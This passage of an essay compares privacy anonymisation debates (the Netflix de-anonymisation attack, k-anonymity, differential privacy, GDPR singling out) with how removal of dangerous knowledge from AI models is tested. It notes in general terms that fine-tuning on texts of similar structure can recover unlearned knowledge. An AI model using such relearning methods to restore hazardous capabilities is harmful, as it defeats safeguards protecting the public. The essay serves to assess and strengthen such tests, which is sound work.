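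This work offers a better way to score query-only attacks on a removal claim than counting forbidden answers. Like any test of outputs, it can't show what the weights contain.

Developers could try to prevent dangerous combinations by removing more of the harmless facts, but this can make the model less safe as well as less useful. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in the code it writes.

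### One victim or many

Failed anonymisation may harm a single person, whereas a weapon can kill thousands of people who have no connection with the data or the developer. The legal test is about likelihood, and the EDPB separates the information's value to an attacker from its sensitivity. An advertiser may pay to learn somebody's hobby, although disclosing it does little harm. Very few people want weapons knowledge, but one of them could do enormous damage with it.

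Privacy failures can also affect millions, so the contrast is not absolute. In 2017 and 2018, a breach at DSG Retail, which owns several British retail chains, affected more than 5.6 million payment cards. In most cases the attackers got only the card number and expiry date. DSG argued that it had no duty to protect this data from people who could not tell whose cards they were. England's Court of Appeal rejected the argument in February 2026. Stalla-Bourdillon reports that the judges held that DSG had to protect the data whatever the thieves could do with it, because the alternative would expose people to real risks of harm. Likewise, a developer that believes a thief could not recover anything from an unlearned model's weights should still guard them just as carefully.

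An assessor can allow for greater harm by setting a stricter limit, as the previous section discussed, but a lack of past cases is harder to make up for. People have tried to identify individuals in many supposedly anonymous datasets, so researchers can estimate how often a suspected match is correct. Branson and colleagues relied on such an estimate. People who learn that a company has exposed their data can also complain to a regulator, which reveals some failures. Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, and nobody owns a fact about a virus or can demand its deletion. A faulty removal test could therefore stay in use for years without anyone noticing.

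This is a reason to distrust low estimates of risk more than in privacy cases, and to rely more on safeguards that still work if the estimate is wrong. The test is still worth using, because a developer that makes no assessment knows even less about the risk.

### When the assumed attackers are too weak

In 2006, Netflix released its customers' film ratings with the dates but without the customers' names. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed how little an attacker needed to know to find a particular person's record. Suppose you remember roughly when a colleague watched six films and what they thought of each one. A program scores how well every record in the file fits what you remember. If the best match is good enough, the program returns it, and you can read everything else the colleague rated.

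Between two and eight ratings were enough to identify a subscriber's record. The dates could be off by 14 days, and some of the ratings could be completely wrong. The attack worked because the data was sparse. Each subscriber had rated only a small part of the catalogue, usually including some films that few others had seen, so the vast majority of records had no similar record in the file. Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, but this did not protect the people in the file, because a close match was unlikely to be a coincidence.

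Narayanan and Shmatikov also changed the definition of success. If $r$ is the target's true record and $r'$ is the attacker's result, the attack succeeds when

$$\Pr[\text{Sim}(r, r') \ge \theta] \ge \omega$$

where Sim measures similarity from 0 to 1. The attacker does not have to find the exact record, only one that is at least $\theta$ similar, with a probability of at least $\omega$. A removal test needs the same tolerance for paraphrases.

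One criticism of $k$-anonymity is that the publisher must decide in advance which details an attacker might know and which are secret. With film ratings, any rating could be either, depending on the person. Testers of unlearning make a similar mistake if they assume that attackers will choose training texts by topic, since training on texts with a similar sentence structure can recover more of the removed knowledge.

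#### The dispute over anonymisation

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argued from Netflix and similar cases that data cannot be both useful and perfectly anonymous. He concluded that lawmakers should stop exempting data from privacy law just because somebody has removed the identifying details. He worried especially that each successful match gives an attacker more information to use on the next dataset, so a release that looks safe today may later help to identify people in another.

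Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers behind the Netflix attack, and the computer scientist Edward Felten went further in *No Silver Bullet* (2014), a reply to a paper that defended de-identification as effective. They objected that low risk estimates are based on artificially limited attackers, who know only the details the estimator has thought of. In their view, such estimates create a false sense of security.

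The legal scholars Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog accepted many of these failures in *Anonymization and Risk* (2016) but disagreed about the remedy. They thought the debate over whether anonymisation "works" had stalled because both sides judged it against perfection. They proposed regulating the process of releasing data, as the law already does for data security. An organisation would have to assess the risk, alter the data, control who gets it and attach conditions, and a regulator would judge whether those steps were reasonable.

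Recent cases and guidance lend some support to this view. In the DSG case, the judge described the security duty as a duty to guard against a risk, not to guarantee an outcome. Stalla-Bourdillon argues that looking at the data alone is too narrow, because data that is safe in a controlled environment may become unsafe when the controls fail. Under draft guidelines from the EDPB and the European Commission on sharing search data, which she also discusses, changes to the data are indispensable, and organisational and contractual controls can complement them.

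For removal claims, which side has the better argument depends largely on how the model is released. Regulating the process suits a hosted model, because the provider can watch for attacks, correct mistakes and withdraw the model. Once someone publishes the weights, a careful process can no longer limit the damage from a mistake, and the objection that the assumed attackers were too weak becomes much more serious.

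Testing is still useful despite the critics' argument. The Netflix attack was itself a test by outsiders, and it disproved a claim the company had believed. The argument is strongest against testers who infer from their own attackers' failure that the risk is 1%.

### Giving legal concepts a mathematical definition

A proof can avoid the need to guess what attackers will do. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim attempted this for one legal concept in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020). They first had to exclude luck. Suppose a file describes 365 people with random birthdays. Somebody who has never seen it can say "the person born on 1 March", and the chance that this describes exactly one person in the file is

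$$365 \times \frac{1}{365} \times \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{364} \approx 0.37$$

A description can match exactly one person by chance, so a unique match alone does not show that the published data revealed anything. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack as singling out only if the attacker uses the published data to produce a description that matches exactly one person in the file and is so specific that it would almost never match anyone by chance.

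They then proved that differential privacy prevents such attacks and that $k$-anonymity does not always prevent them. The EU's 2014 opinion on anonymisation had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that $k$-anonymity removed the risk of singling out and differential privacy might not. Cohen and Nissim consider preventing these attacks necessary but not sufficient for anonymity under the GDPR. A court could also decide that their definition does not match what the law means, but the definition makes that disagreement precise enough to resolve. The proof also addresses Narayanan and Felten's complaint, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

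A similar definition for dangerous knowledge would be very valuable, but differential privacy is a poor model for it. It protects single records, and the guarantee weakens as the number of records grows, because the $\varepsilon$ for a group is up to $\varepsilon$ for one record times the size of the group. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one document and 1,000 documents contain the same fact, the limit for all of them together is

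$$e^{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = e^{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{43}$$

which rules out nothing. Certified unlearning avoids this problem only if the developer can find all 1,000 documents.

Differential privacy also hides individuals but preserves general lessons. In a removal claim, the general lesson may be the dangerous part, so the guarantee could preserve the very knowledge that was meant to be removed. The measure proposed by Glukhov and colleagues is a better starting point because it concerns what the attacker learns rather than which record the answer came from. But to turn it into a guarantee, someone would still have to specify which questions are dangerous and what each attacker already knows.
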